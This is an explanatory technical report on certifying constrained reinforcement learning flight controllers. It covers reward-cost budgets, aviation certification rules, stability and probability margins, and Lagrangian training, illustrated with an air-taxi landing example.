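# Certifying Safety Margins of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policies for Safety-Critical Control

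## Control policies, safety limits and certification

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an automatic controller to maximise a reward while keeping its total cost under a limit that an engineer has fixed beforehand. The reward measures how well the controller does its task, and the cost measures unsafe behaviour. The method suits aircraft, robots and vehicles because their designers usually know a safety limit before they know anything about the controller.

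Aircraft also need certification, meaning that a public authority must find a design safe for a stated use before it can enter routine commercial service. Showing an authority that a controller will respect a limit in flight is a separate task from training it to do so. The mathematics for the training is decades old, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that the American and European aviation authorities have issued only initial guidance on how to show that a controller will respect its limits.

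### The control loop and the policy

A controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the system being controlled, which engineers call the plant. The controller turns the measurements into a command, actuators such as motors or control surfaces carry it out, the plant responds, and the sensors measure the plant again.

Shankar, Prachand and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck*, built a control loop for a 3.2 kg quadcopter that lands on a platform rising and falling like a ship's deck. A camera under the quadcopter detects a marker on the deck 20 times a second, and an onboard computer uses the image to estimate position, speed and tilt relative to the deck. These estimates, the direction of gravity and the previous command make up the controller's 17 inputs. The controller outputs three velocities and a rate of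 turn, which a conventional autopilot converts into motor commands.

The policy is the rule that turns what the controller observes into an action. In classical control, an engineer derives this rule from equations of motion. Here it is a neural network, and reinforcement learning set its weights by trial and error. Shankar and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated quadcopters in parallel, 48 steps at a time. After each batch, the training algorithm compared the rewards that followed the policy's actions with those a second network had predicted. It then made the actions that did better than predicted more likely and the others less likely. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, restricts how much the policy can change in one update. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025), which applies the same algorithm to air taxi traffic, gives stability as the reason for this restriction.

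One batch contains 196,608 decisions, or about 2.7 hours of simulated flying, and the main training took about three hours on a desktop computer. No real aircraft could gather experience that fast, and a simulated crash damages nothing. But the policy learns the simulator's physics, which never exactly match the real ones, so the team varied the simulated mass, delays, sensor errors and rotor thrust. They then retrained the network for a while with the real vision software in the loop.

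In real flight tests, all 51 landings ended on the deck. Half of the 20 camera-guided landings needed more than one attempt because a safety filter, a separate component that can overrule the policy, broke off descents that were going wrong. In two of the 51 landings, the speed relative to the deck exceeded the team's own limit of 0.5 m/s when the motors cut out. A policy can therefore complete its task every time and still occasionally exceed a limit, which a success rate of 100 per cent would not show.

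### Reward, cost and budget

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. In the version that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give, it consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the present state and action contain everything that helps to predict the next state. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action in each state. One complete run of the task, such as one landing, is an episode, and training looks for the policy with the largest expected return:

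J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over everything random, namely the starting position, the wind and the policy's choices.

The discount factor, γ, makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. Shankar and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so at 20 steps a second, a reward five seconds away counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, of the same reward now. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no fixed end. If the task does end, one can set γ to 1 and add up the rewards without discounting.

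Safety can go into the reward as a penalty. Shankar and colleagues also penalized their policy whenever it descended too fast to brake in the height it had left, which halved the median contact speed in simulation. But the penalty's weight is hard to choose. If it is too small, the highest-scoring policy is dangerous, and if it is too large, the highest-scoring policy may hover and never land. An authority that wants to limit how often an event occurs also has no obvious way to work out that frequency from a penalty weight.

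The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two apart. The standard reference is Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, who studied a single controller with several objectives, for instance delay, loss and throughput, and had it minimise one of them subject to limits on the others. Safe reinforcement learning has taken over this model with a change of sign. Each step now carries a cost c(s, a) beside its reward, often 1 when the system is past a safety limit and 0 otherwise, and the designer fixes a budget d for the episode:

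maximise E[ total reward ] subject to E[ total cost ] ≤ d

Kushwaha and colleagues allow any number of costs, each with its own budget. A policy that satisfies all the constraints is feasible, and the solution of the CMDP is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. A policy's slack is the budget minus the policy's true expected cost.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the true expected reward and cost are those under the real dynamics, which the learner does not know. A simulator only estimates the cost, so a policy that stays well below the cost limit in training may have no margin in flight if real gusts are stronger than simulated ones.

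Papers also differ in how they discount cost, which matters for safety. Kushwaha and colleagues discount cost at the same rate as reward. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give cost its own discount factor. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts reward but not cost, so an unsafe moment counts the same whenever it happens. This last convention is the sensible one for a landing, where safety in the final steps is important. With γ at 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, discounting the cost would give a violation at the final step about 1/23,000 of the weight of a violation at the first.

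An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains, but in a CMDP the best policy may have to randomise. For example, an aircraft might have a budget of 1 and a choice between a wide route with an expected cost of 0 and a quicker, closer route with an expected cost of 2. The best policy then picks between the routes at random, with equal probability, which uses up the budget exactly. This policy is optimal, but it would be odd to present to an aviation authority. It arises because the constraint limits only the average cost, so individual episodes can exceed the budget.

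So far the policy has had access to the full state. Partial observability means that the sensors do not reveal the full state, so the policy must act on its history of observations. The quadcopter faces this problem because how hard it lands depends on the deck's motion over the next few seconds, which no onboard sensor can measure in advance. A belief is the probability distribution over possible states, given all observations so far. For example, after a noisy range sensor reads 12 m, the belief might lie mostly between 11 and 13 m, with a small probability below 10 m.

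### What a certificate covers

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases, and the FAA and the applicant agree early on what will count as evidence. The FAA first sets the certification basis, the set of rules that the design must meet. The applicant then writes a plan for each rule, naming the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations that will show compliance, and the FAA reviews the plans before testing starts. Inspections and flight tests come later, in what the FAA calls the most rigorous phase, and must show that the aircraft operates safely "in all defined conditions".

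Federal rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, require the applicant to show compliance with every applicable requirement and tell the FAA how it did so. The FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft "unsafe for the category in which certification is requested". Safety in this sense is always judged for a particular use. The same rules let the FAA approve a restricted-category aircraft for crop spraying or cloud seeding if it is safe under the limitations prescribed for that work, but that approval does not cover carrying passengers across a city. The operating limitations are part of the certificate, according to CustomsMobile's *14 CFR 21.41*.

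The applicant has to show that a learned controller is safe within its operating domain, not everywhere. The operating domain is the set of stated conditions under which the authority approves the controller to work, such as wind limits, minimum visibility and specific landing sites. The applicant must define these conditions and produce evidence that covers them up to their limits. Where existing rules do not fit a novel design feature, the FAA writes special conditions that must establish an equivalent level of safety. A neural network flying a landing approach in a passenger aircraft would almost certainly need special conditions.

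Europe has similar rules. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), the design of a product needs a type certificate, and changes to that design also need certification. Certifying changes is awkward for machine learning because retraining a network changes the controller. *Special Condition VTOL* (Tauszig, 2024) describes the requirements that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies air taxis, wrote for aircraft that take off and land vertically on several rotors. These requirements also depend on how the aircraft is used. An aircraft falls into the stricter of two categories if it carries paying passengers or flies over a congested area, and a city air taxi does both.

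In November 2026 the two leading American air taxi developers, Joby and Archer, were still working towards FAA type certificates and had postponed their first US passenger operations to 2027, as reported in AVweb's *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*. Archer's newly authorised demonstration flights have a pilot on board.

### An air taxi and a building

Suppose a trained policy flies an air taxi's landing approach by itself. A building stands beside the approach path, and the aircraft must stay at least 10 m from it. The policy makes 10 decisions a second for 100 seconds, so one approach is an episode of 1,000 decisions. The aircraft makes three approaches per flight hour, which take five minutes and 3,000 decisions in total. A noisy range sensor measures the distance to the building.

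The cost is 1 for every decision at which the true distance is below 10 m, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the total cost of an approach is the number of decisions made while too close, from 0 to 1,000. A budget of d = 1 would allow an average of one such decision per approach, or a tenth of a second below 10 m. The simulator can compute the cost exactly because it has the true distance, whereas the aircraft in flight has only the noisy reading.

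Passing closer to the building shortens the approach and so earns more reward, which puts reward in conflict with safety. (The saving is only a few seconds, so the arithmetic can treat every approach as lasting 100 seconds.) In still air with a perfect sensor, the best path that never breaks the limit passes the building at exactly 10 m. If the budget allows some cost, and incurring cost shortens the path, the best policy uses the whole budget. Maximising reward under a constraint drives the slack towards zero, so any margin a certificate requires has to come from somewhere else, such as a stricter limit in training than in flight.

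The 10 m limit is a round figure chosen for the calculation, but real approaches have similar limits. For city centres, Tauszig describes a funnel-shaped volume above the landing pad that obstacles must stay out of and the aircraft must stay inside. For an aircraft that just fits in a 12 m circle, the agency's first reference volume measures 24 by 24 m at the pad and 48 by 36 m at a height of 30 m. Certification against this volume is optional and tests whether an average pilot (replaced by the policy in the example) can hold the trajectory in various winds and after the worst failures the rules require the designer to consider.

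What, then, would the manufacturer have to show? Suppose the engineers have finished training and frozen the network's weights. At least three different statements about it could pass for "the air taxi keeps its distance":

1. Over many approaches, the average number of decisions inside 10 m is at most d.
2. The probability that an approach comes inside 10 m at any point is at most some small number p.
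3. No approach within the operating domain ever comes inside 10 m.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) limits the expected cumulative cost. Kushwaha and colleagues come close to limiting the probability of a violation by assigning a cost of 1 only on entry into a failure state, which makes the expected cost equal to the probability of failure. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), control engineers have traditionally considered a system safe if it provably stays within a set of safe states under nominal conditions, and neural network policies are hard to verify in that way.

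The evidence researchers usually offer doesn't answer any of the three questions very well. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) lists the common measures as cumulative reward, average return and landing success rate. More test flights help, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* points out that no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour over a large input space.

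The question is therefore which of the three statements the applicant must show for one fixed policy flying the real aircraft, with its noisy sensor, in every condition of the stated operating domain. It also includes how much margin the applicant must show, in metres, in probability or in tolerance to change in the control loop, and what combination of proof, testing and design the applicant must use.

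## What certification requires of a safety margin

In certification, "margin" can mean a distance, a tolerance to change in the control loop, or a probability. The distance margin is how far the air taxi is from its 10 m limit. The stability margin is how much stronger or more delayed the aircraft's responses can become before the controller loses control. The probability margin is the gap between how often a dangerous event happens and the highest rate the authority will accept.

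An aircraft can have a large safety margin of one kind and a small margin of another. An air taxi that plans to pass 30 m from a building has a large distance margin. But if its control loop is close to instability, one sluggish actuator could make it swing from side to side, and 30 m may not be enough.

### Distance to the limit

The air taxi has to plan to pass more than 10 m from the building because its sensor is inexact, its response comes late and the wind pushes it. Engineers can give each effect an allowance in metres and add them up:

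planned distance = 10 m + sensor allowance + delay allowance + gust allowance

This example uses invented figures. Suppose the range sensor's error stays constant during an approach but varies between approaches, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The sensor then overestimates the distance by more than 1.5 m in about one approach in a thousand, so an allowance of 1.5 m covers the rest. If the aircraft drifts towards the building at 2 m/s and takes 0.3 seconds to respond to a measurement, it drifts 0.6 m in that time. A gust that accelerates it sideways at 1 m/s² for one second moves it 0.5 m, and it needs another 0.5 m to stop at the same rate. The allowances total 3.1 m, so the air taxi should plan to pass at 13.1 m.

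Adding the allowances is cautious, since the worst sensor error, the fastest drift and the strongest gust rarely coincide. But the sum covers only the effects that somebody has thought of. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on aircraft system safety, lists eleven principles of fail-safe design, including a margin for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". That margin would be added to the 3.1 m.

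With a learned policy, the engineers also have to decide how to include the allowance in training. If the simulator reproduces the sensor error, the delay and the gusts, a policy trained with a limit of 10 m will learn to stay further away, but only as far as its budget requires. Raising the training limit to 13.1 m makes the allowance explicit. Doing both counts some effects twice, which reduces the reward slightly but errs on the safe side.

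### Tolerance to change in the control loop

A correction that arrives late enough makes an oscillation larger instead of smaller. An allowance in metres does not cover this second effect of delay. Clements sets out the two standard measures of this danger in *Time Domain Stability Margin Assessment*, a study of NASA's heavy rocket, the Space Launch System.

Suppose the air taxi swings gently from side to side. The controller measures the swing and commands corrections, which produce a swing of their own at the same frequency, but with a different size and some delay. The gain is the ratio of the two sizes. Engineers usually state it in decibels (dB), as 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so a gain of 1 is 0 dB and a gain of 2 is about 6 dB. The phase lag is the delay as a share of a full cycle of 360 degrees:

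phase lag = 360° × frequency × delay

Corrections that arrive half a cycle late, a phase lag of 180 degrees, push the aircraft further off course. The swing then sustains itself if the loop gain is 1 and grows if the gain is higher. The gain margin is how much the gain can rise before the swing sustains itself, and the phase margin is how much extra lag the loop can take before the same thing happens.

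The customary margins are 6 dB of gain and 45 degrees of phase. Townsend and Raymond (1975), in *Background Information and User Guide for MIL-F-9490D*, explain the US Air Force specification that requires them for most of an aircraft's motions at normal airspeeds. Faster motions, in which the airframe bends, need 8 dB and 60 degrees. At the aircraft's limit airspeed, ordinary motions need only 4.5 dB and 30 degrees. The specification also requires 6 dB at zero airspeed, which is relevant to an aircraft that lands vertically. NASA's minimum for the rocket is 6 dB and 30 degrees.

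With a gain margin of 6 dB, the air taxi could respond twice as strongly as its designers expected and the loop would still be stable. The delay allowed by a 45-degree phase margin depends on the frequency at which the gain is 1. Clements gives about 0.2 Hz for the rocket, which allows a delay of 0.625 seconds, or about six of the air taxi's decisions. In a faster loop, where that frequency is 1 Hz, the allowed delay is 0.125 seconds, or just over one decision.

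Townsend and Raymond justify the figures by noting that they lie in the range that had worked on earlier aircraft. The margins cover errors in the mathematical model, manufacturing tolerances, wear, faulty maintenance and the small modifications that accumulate over years of service. Model errors can be hard to find before the real equipment runs. When engineers first installed a new automatic control system on a B-52 bomber, the control column oscillated 4.2 times a second in ground tests, more and more strongly, until the system disconnected itself. The engineers fixed the problem by lowering the gain near that frequency and moving a force sensor.

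All these definitions assume a linear loop, in which doubling the input doubles the output. Otherwise, the loop's gain and phase lag at each frequency can depend on the size of the swing. A neural network is not linear. It might produce no correction for a deviation of half a metre, a sharp correction for 2 m, and one beyond the motors' capacity for 5 m. The gain would differ in each case, so the policy has no single gain margin. Conventional aircraft have a milder version of this problem because their controls have some play and a maximum speed. Townsend and Raymond advise analysing small, medium and large movements separately, and they consider simulation better than linear analysis for such effects.

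Engineers can linearise a neural controller at many operating points. At each point, they replace the network with its slopes, meaning how much each output changes for a small change in each input. The slopes act as fixed gains, from which engineers can calculate the usual margins. If the network has a memory, the linear model must include it. For the air taxi, the engineers would repeat the calculation along the whole approach, in different winds and with different loads. Clements did this for a conventional controller at every second of the rocket's ascent. However, the results hold only for small deviations from the chosen points, and a network's slopes can change sharply between those points.

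A more direct method is to run the full simulation and add gain or delay to the commands until the controller loses control. Clements raised the gain in steps of 0.2 dB and the delay in steps of 0.02 seconds, and took the margin to be the added gain or delay at which the rocket's rotation first diverged. With the standard controller, the gain margins for the rocket's main turning motions matched the linear predictions to within 0.2 dB.

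The match was worse when the rocket's adaptive controller, which changes its own gain in flight, was switched on. In theory the controller adds 6 dB of gain margin, but it added between 3 and 6 dB, partly because the engines reached their swivel limits. It also reduced the phase margin in most cases. The theory overstated the gain margin by up to 3 dB, a factor of 1.4, even though this controller was much simpler than a neural network.

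Injecting delay works less well for a landing. Clements found that an instability usually takes at least 10 to 20 seconds to become detectable. An air taxi that became unstable in the last ten seconds of its approach might land before the instability was detectable in simulation, so the engineers would have to prolong the test, for instance by having the aircraft hover beside the building.

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues tried another substitute on a NASA F-15 jet's neural network controller, which kept learning in flight. They fitted a simple linear model to the aircraft's response at different frequencies to judge how well a pilot could handle it. The model matched the undamaged aircraft well, but the match was worse after simulated damage, when the network had adapted. This kind of fit is therefore weakest in the abnormal conditions where a stability margin is most useful.

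### How rare a catastrophe must be

The FAA's guidance, AC 25.1309-1B, describes one accepted way for makers of large airplanes to comply with the system safety rule. It is not binding, and the FAA will consider other methods. The applicant first lists the failure conditions, the dangerous effects that failures or errors could have, such as an automatic approach that steers the airplane into a building. The severity of each effect then determines how rare it must be, averaged over all flight hours of all aircraft of that type.

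IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has a comparable scale of four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that works continuously or more than once a year, the industrial sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs puts SIL 1 at 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour and SIL 2 at 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. *Rationale*, a comparison of safety standards by the chip maker Microchip, puts SIL 3 at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ failures per hour and SIL 4 at 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸.

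| Severity of the effect (FAA) | Probability per flight hour, order of magnitude | IEC 61508 band with the same upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: slight reduction in safety margins | 10⁻³ or less | None |
| Major: significant reduction in safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | SIL 1 (10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous: large reduction in safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less | SIL 3 (10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷) |
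| Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | None (SIL 4 is 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸) |

The two scales measure slightly different things, because a SIL applies to one protective function and the FAA's figure applies to one dangerous effect on the aircraft. Still, a function at the highest SIL could fail up to ten times as often as the FAA accepts for a catastrophe.

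The figure of 10⁻⁹ dates from Concorde. According to the FAA, the British authority estimated in the 1960s that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and attributed 10 per cent of them to aircraft systems. That gave a combined limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system hazards. Checking every hazard against a combined limit proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each one 10⁻⁹ per hour. *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) reports that EASA planned to apply the same figure to air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

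No single failure in an aircraft may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. The applicant has to assume that any one component will fail during a flight and show that the aircraft survives. The FAA also counts several failures as one if the applicant cannot show that they are independent.

This rule is a serious obstacle for a policy that flies the approach alone. Installing the same network on two computers protects against a broken computer, but both copies will make the same mistake if they receive the same sensor readings. The FAA lists design errors and shared sensors among the common causes that can defeat a backup. A useful backup would have to work differently from the policy and preferably use a different sensor.

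### Design errors and development assurance

Even for ordinary equipment, engineers calculate a figure such as 10⁻⁹ from the failure rates of components. They do not measure it directly, as one would by flying the network for long enough and counting the crossings. Suppose each of two flight computers fails once in 100,000 flight hours, a rate that service records can confirm. If the failures are independent, the probability that both computers fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is below 10⁻⁹ and did not require observing a billion hours of flight.

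This multiplication works for random breakdowns. It does not work for a wrong sign in a computer program, because every copy contains the mistake from the first day and will malfunction whenever the triggering conditions occur. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component no longer works as intended, and an error as a mistake by a person, for instance in the requirements, design or implementation. Errors can cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures.

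Engineers traditionally found design errors by testing a system exhaustively, and they still can for simple systems. For complex ones, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's possible states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. The applicant may then use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors. They must define all the requirements, check that these are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The worse the possible effects of an error, the more rigorous the work must be. For software, the FAA refers to the industry standard DO-178.

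A conventional safety assessment of the air taxi would use failure rates for the sensors, computers and motors. For the software, it would rely on development assurance, which concerns the rigour of the development process and does not produce a failure rate. The FAA says its probability figures apply only to "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard.

IEC 61508 also treats design faults separately from random breakdowns. Voting on its third edition closed in November 2026. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists the changes, including a clearer distinction between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that a component has achieved. Systematic capability concerns confidence in the component's design.

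### Whether a policy's mistakes are errors or failures

Suppose the air taxi's frozen policy occasionally steers inside 10 m although every component is working. One can call this a design error, because the network doesn't wear out and, unless it randomises on purpose, always gives the same command after the same observations. If the command is wrong, it was already wrong when training ended, and every aircraft in the fleet has the same flaw. On this reading, the applicant must provide the authority with development assurance for the network but doesn't have to provide a probability for the error.

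Development assurance relies on people being able to find and correct errors. A programmer can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves, but nobody can do this for a single weight in a neural network, because training sets all the weights together and no requirement corresponds to any one of them. Developers can still check the requirements, the training data, the simulator and the program that runs the network, but the learned policy that steers the aircraft is the part they can inspect least. Regulators are still writing rules to address this problem.

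Engineers can also treat the mistakes as random performance failures that occur at some rate. The network is fixed, but wind and sensor noise vary, so some fraction of approaches will include a situation it handles badly. That fraction has a definite value over all approaches in the operating domain, even if nobody knows it. Treating mistakes this way suits constrained reinforcement learning, which already works with expected costs, and gives engineers a rate to measure.

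A policy's error rate also depends on its surroundings. A policy that errs once in a million approaches in one city may err once in a thousand in a windier one. The errors are not independent, since one unusual wind pattern could cause every air taxi in the city to make the same mistake on the same afternoon. Engineers therefore can't multiply the error rates of two copies of the policy to find the chance that both fail, as they can with computers. Measuring a rate near 10⁻⁹ directly would take an impractical number of flights.

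The first reading fits the FAA's definitions better, because a network that was never right about some situation has not stopped working as intended, but the second better describes what passengers would experience. An applicant would probably need both assurance for the way the network was developed and a statistical estimate for the whole loop of policy, sensors and wind. Calling the mistakes random would not exempt the policy from the rule on single failures, which makes a policy unacceptable if it can cause a catastrophe by itself, however rarely.

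### The allowance for the air taxi

Suppose the authority counts any approach that comes inside 10 m as catastrophic. The air taxi makes three approaches per flight hour, so the allowance for each is

10⁻⁹ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is one approach in three billion. An air taxi making three approaches an hour would need about 114,000 years of continuous flight to make that many.

The FAA has a special rule for dangers that arise in only one phase of flight. The applicant calculates the probability per flight and divides it by one hour, whatever the real length of the flight. With one approach per flight, this would allow 10⁻⁹ per approach. The rule prevents the maker of a long-haul airplane from averaging a landing risk over many hours of cruise, but for 20-minute flights it is more lenient by a factor of three. The FAA can still accept a difference of that size as "on the order of" when an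 applicant calculates such small probabilities. The stricter figure of 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ is the better target here because it keeps the total for each real flight hour at 10⁻⁹.

Counting every crossing as catastrophic is strict, since passing the building at 9.9 m injures nobody. If the authority classed a crossing as a major failure condition, the allowance would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per approach, or one in 300,000; if it classed a crossing as hazardous, the allowance would be one in 30 million. In either case, only a collision would have to meet the catastrophic limit of one in three billion. The choice of class changes the target by a factor of up to 10,000, so the applicant should agree on it with the authority before training starts.

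The target also affects the distance. The earlier sensor allowance of 1.5 m covered all but one approach in a thousand. Covering all but one in three billion requires an allowance of about 6.2 standard deviations, or 3.1 m, which raises the planned distance from 13.1 to 14.7 m. This small increase is enough only if even extremely rare errors follow the normal distribution, and a reflection from a glass wall could produce an error that would be practically impossible under that distribution. The FAA expects applicants to justify such assumptions, and to build in extra caution where they cannot validate them. The calculation also assigns the whole allowance to the sensor and leaves nothing for the policy's own mistakes.

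The rarity of bad weather relaxes the requirement only to a limited extent. The FAA accepts a probability of 1 in 100 per flight for a crosswind above 20 knots during takeoff or landing. If the policy crossed the line only in such winds, it would be allowed to do so in one of 30 million windy approaches. But the 1-in-100 figure is for large airplanes, not for winds between city buildings, and the FAA generally does not accept designs in which a single failure combined with bad weather could cause a catastrophe.

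An independent backup would help far more. If the policy erred once in 10,000 approaches and a separate safety filter missed one in 300,000 of those errors, the probability of both failing on a given approach would be 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. This holds only if the filter's misses are independent of the policy's errors, which would be hard to show if both relied on the same range sensor.

The training budget is far from any of these figures. With d = 1, the air taxi could be inside 10 m for one decision on every approach, about three billion times as often as the catastrophic allowance permits.

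## Training with separate reward and safety objectives

Passing closer to the building earns the air taxi more reward but incurs more cost, so training needs a rule for trading one against the other. Engineers can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost. They can keep the expected cost within a budget, as the CMDP does. Or they can rank safety strictly first, so that reward only decides between equally safe policies.

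An example with invented figures shows how far these rules differ. Suppose the air taxi has only three policies to choose from:

- Policy A passes close to the building. Its expected reward is 10 and its expected cost is 40, or four seconds inside 10 m per approach.
- Policy B keeps further away, with an expected reward of 6 and an expected cost of 20.
- Policy C hovers at a distance and never lands, so its reward and cost are both 0.

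The budget is 25, which is much looser than the earlier budget of 1, but *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) also uses 25 on nine standard test tasks.

### Penalty, budget or strict ranking

With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, policy A scores 10 − 40λ, policy B scores 6 − 20λ and policy C scores 0, so the value of λ determines which policy scores highest.

With a budget, the controller can also choose between policies at random before each approach. If it flies A with probability p and B otherwise, the expected reward is 6 + 4p and the expected cost is 20 + 20p. The largest p within the budget is 0.25, which gives an expected reward of 7 at an expected cost of 25, and no mix that includes C gives a higher expected reward within the budget.

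| Rule | Policy chosen | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty below 0.2 | A | 10 | 40 |
| Penalty between 0.2 and 0.3 | B | 6 | 20 |
| Penalty above 0.3 | C | 0 | 0 |
| Budget of 25 | A on a quarter of approaches, B on the rest | 7 | 25 |
| Safety strictly first | C | 0 | 0 |

No fixed penalty makes the best policy within the budget score higher than every other policy. At a penalty of exactly 0.2, A, B and every mix of the two score 2, so training could end with A, which is 15 over the budget.

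The useful range of penalties can be narrow in practice too. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe strip. With a penalty of 1, the robot earned a high reward but incurred very high safety costs. With a penalty of 5, it kept those costs down but never learned to earn any reward. The range also varies by task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of fixed penalties from 0.3 to 1,000 on five simulated tasks. The largest penalty that kept at least three quarters of the unpenalised reward was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in two.

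*LC-SAC* (2026) compares a constraint with a reward term in simulated quadcopter flight, although its constraint concerns stability rather than a cost budget. Moving the constraint into the reward, with an automatically calibrated weight, cut performance by 93 to 94 per cent on both three-dimensional tasks because the added term overwhelmed the task reward. A hand-tuned weight might have done better, but finding it would have taken extra work.

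Some methods penalise only the part of the expected cost that exceeds the budget. In the example, any such penalty above 0.2 per unit gives the same optimum as enforcing the budget, because each unit of cost beyond 25 adds only 0.2 to the reward. Engineers don't know this threshold in advance, and choosing a very large penalty to be sure of exceeding it can amplify errors in the estimates that guide training, as Belouadah and colleagues note.

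Strict ranking works well if some useful policy has no cost. In still air with a perfect sensor, many landing paths never come inside 10 m, and ranking would select the quickest of them. With random gusts, every landing has some chance of a crossing. Because any reduction in cost outweighs any amount of reward, the air taxi ends up hovering instead of landing. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe an earlier method that ranked its objectives after replacing the safety constraint with a more cautious one. Its policies were safe even during training, but Chow and colleagues consider such methods too conservative.

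### Zero slack and random choices

The best policy within the budget again uses all of it, so its slack is zero. Raising the budget from 25 to 26 would increase A's share from 25 to 30 per cent and the reward from 7 to 7.2. The price of safety is therefore 0.2 units of reward per unit of cost. This price is the Lagrange multiplier, and at the optimum it obeys a simple rule:

multiplier × slack = 0

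If the budget restricts the policy at all, the multiplier is positive and the slack must be zero. There is slack only if the most rewarding policy would stay within the budget anyway, which makes the constraint unnecessary.

A policy with a true expected cost of 25 will average more than 25 in about half of all test campaigns, even if the simulator is perfect. Training with a tighter budget helps, but the optimal policy then uses all of that budget. In real training, Belouadah and colleagues' own method also finished close to the limit of 25, with costs between 23.4 and 24.4 on the four navigation tasks they tested.

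The optimum also chooses randomly between two policies, like the earlier choice between two routes, so the air taxi flies a policy with an expected cost of 40 on a quarter of its approaches. Kushwaha and colleagues give the mathematical background. A policy determines how often the system visits each state and takes each action there, and expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. Linear programming can therefore find the exact optimum for a small problem with known dynamics. Deterministic policies are the corners of the set of possible frequencies. The cost limit usually cuts an edge between two corners, and the best policy lies at that cut, so it is a mix of the two deterministic policies.

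If the authority required a deterministic policy, the best choice in the example would be B, which gives up one unit of reward and leaves a slack of 5. A real air taxi could pass the building at any distance, so some fixed path between A and B would probably do about as well as the mix. Randomising matters more when the options are distinct, such as passing the building on the left or the right.

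Training also introduces randomness. Achiam and colleagues, like most researchers in the field, used policies that randomly vary every action so that training can discover better ones. Engineers can switch this variation off before flight, but this produces a different policy, so they have to measure its cost again.

### The Lagrangian method step by step

Engineers rarely know the right price in advance. The Lagrangian method searches for it during training. It starts from a formula that combines the expected reward J, the expected cost J_C and the budget d:

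L = J − λ(J_C − d)

Training looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible and the multiplier λ that makes it as small as possible. As Kushwaha and colleagues show, for any fixed λ this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step earns r − λc. Engineers can therefore build the method on almost any standard algorithm. One round of training goes like this:

1. The current policy flies a batch of simulated approaches, and the training program records the reward and the cost of each decision separately.
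2. One network learns to predict future reward and another learns to predict future cost. From these predictions, the program estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much more reward or cost it leads to than the policy's average action in the same state.
3. The program subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage. It then updates the single policy network so that actions with a high combined value become more likely.
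4. The program compares the batch's average cost with the budget and adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α × (average cost − d))

The step size α determines how fast the multiplier changes. The multiplier, and with it the penalty on cost, rises when the policy is over budget and falls when it is under budget, but never below zero.

Suppose α is 0.003, λ starts at 0, and training immediately switches to whichever of the three policies scores highest. Policy A scores highest at first. Its cost is 15 over the budget, so λ rises by 0.045 per round and reaches 0.225 after five rounds. Policy B then scores highest. Its cost is 5 under the budget, so λ falls by 0.015 per round until it drops below 0.2 and A scores highest again. From then on, training repeats a cycle of one round of A and three rounds of B.

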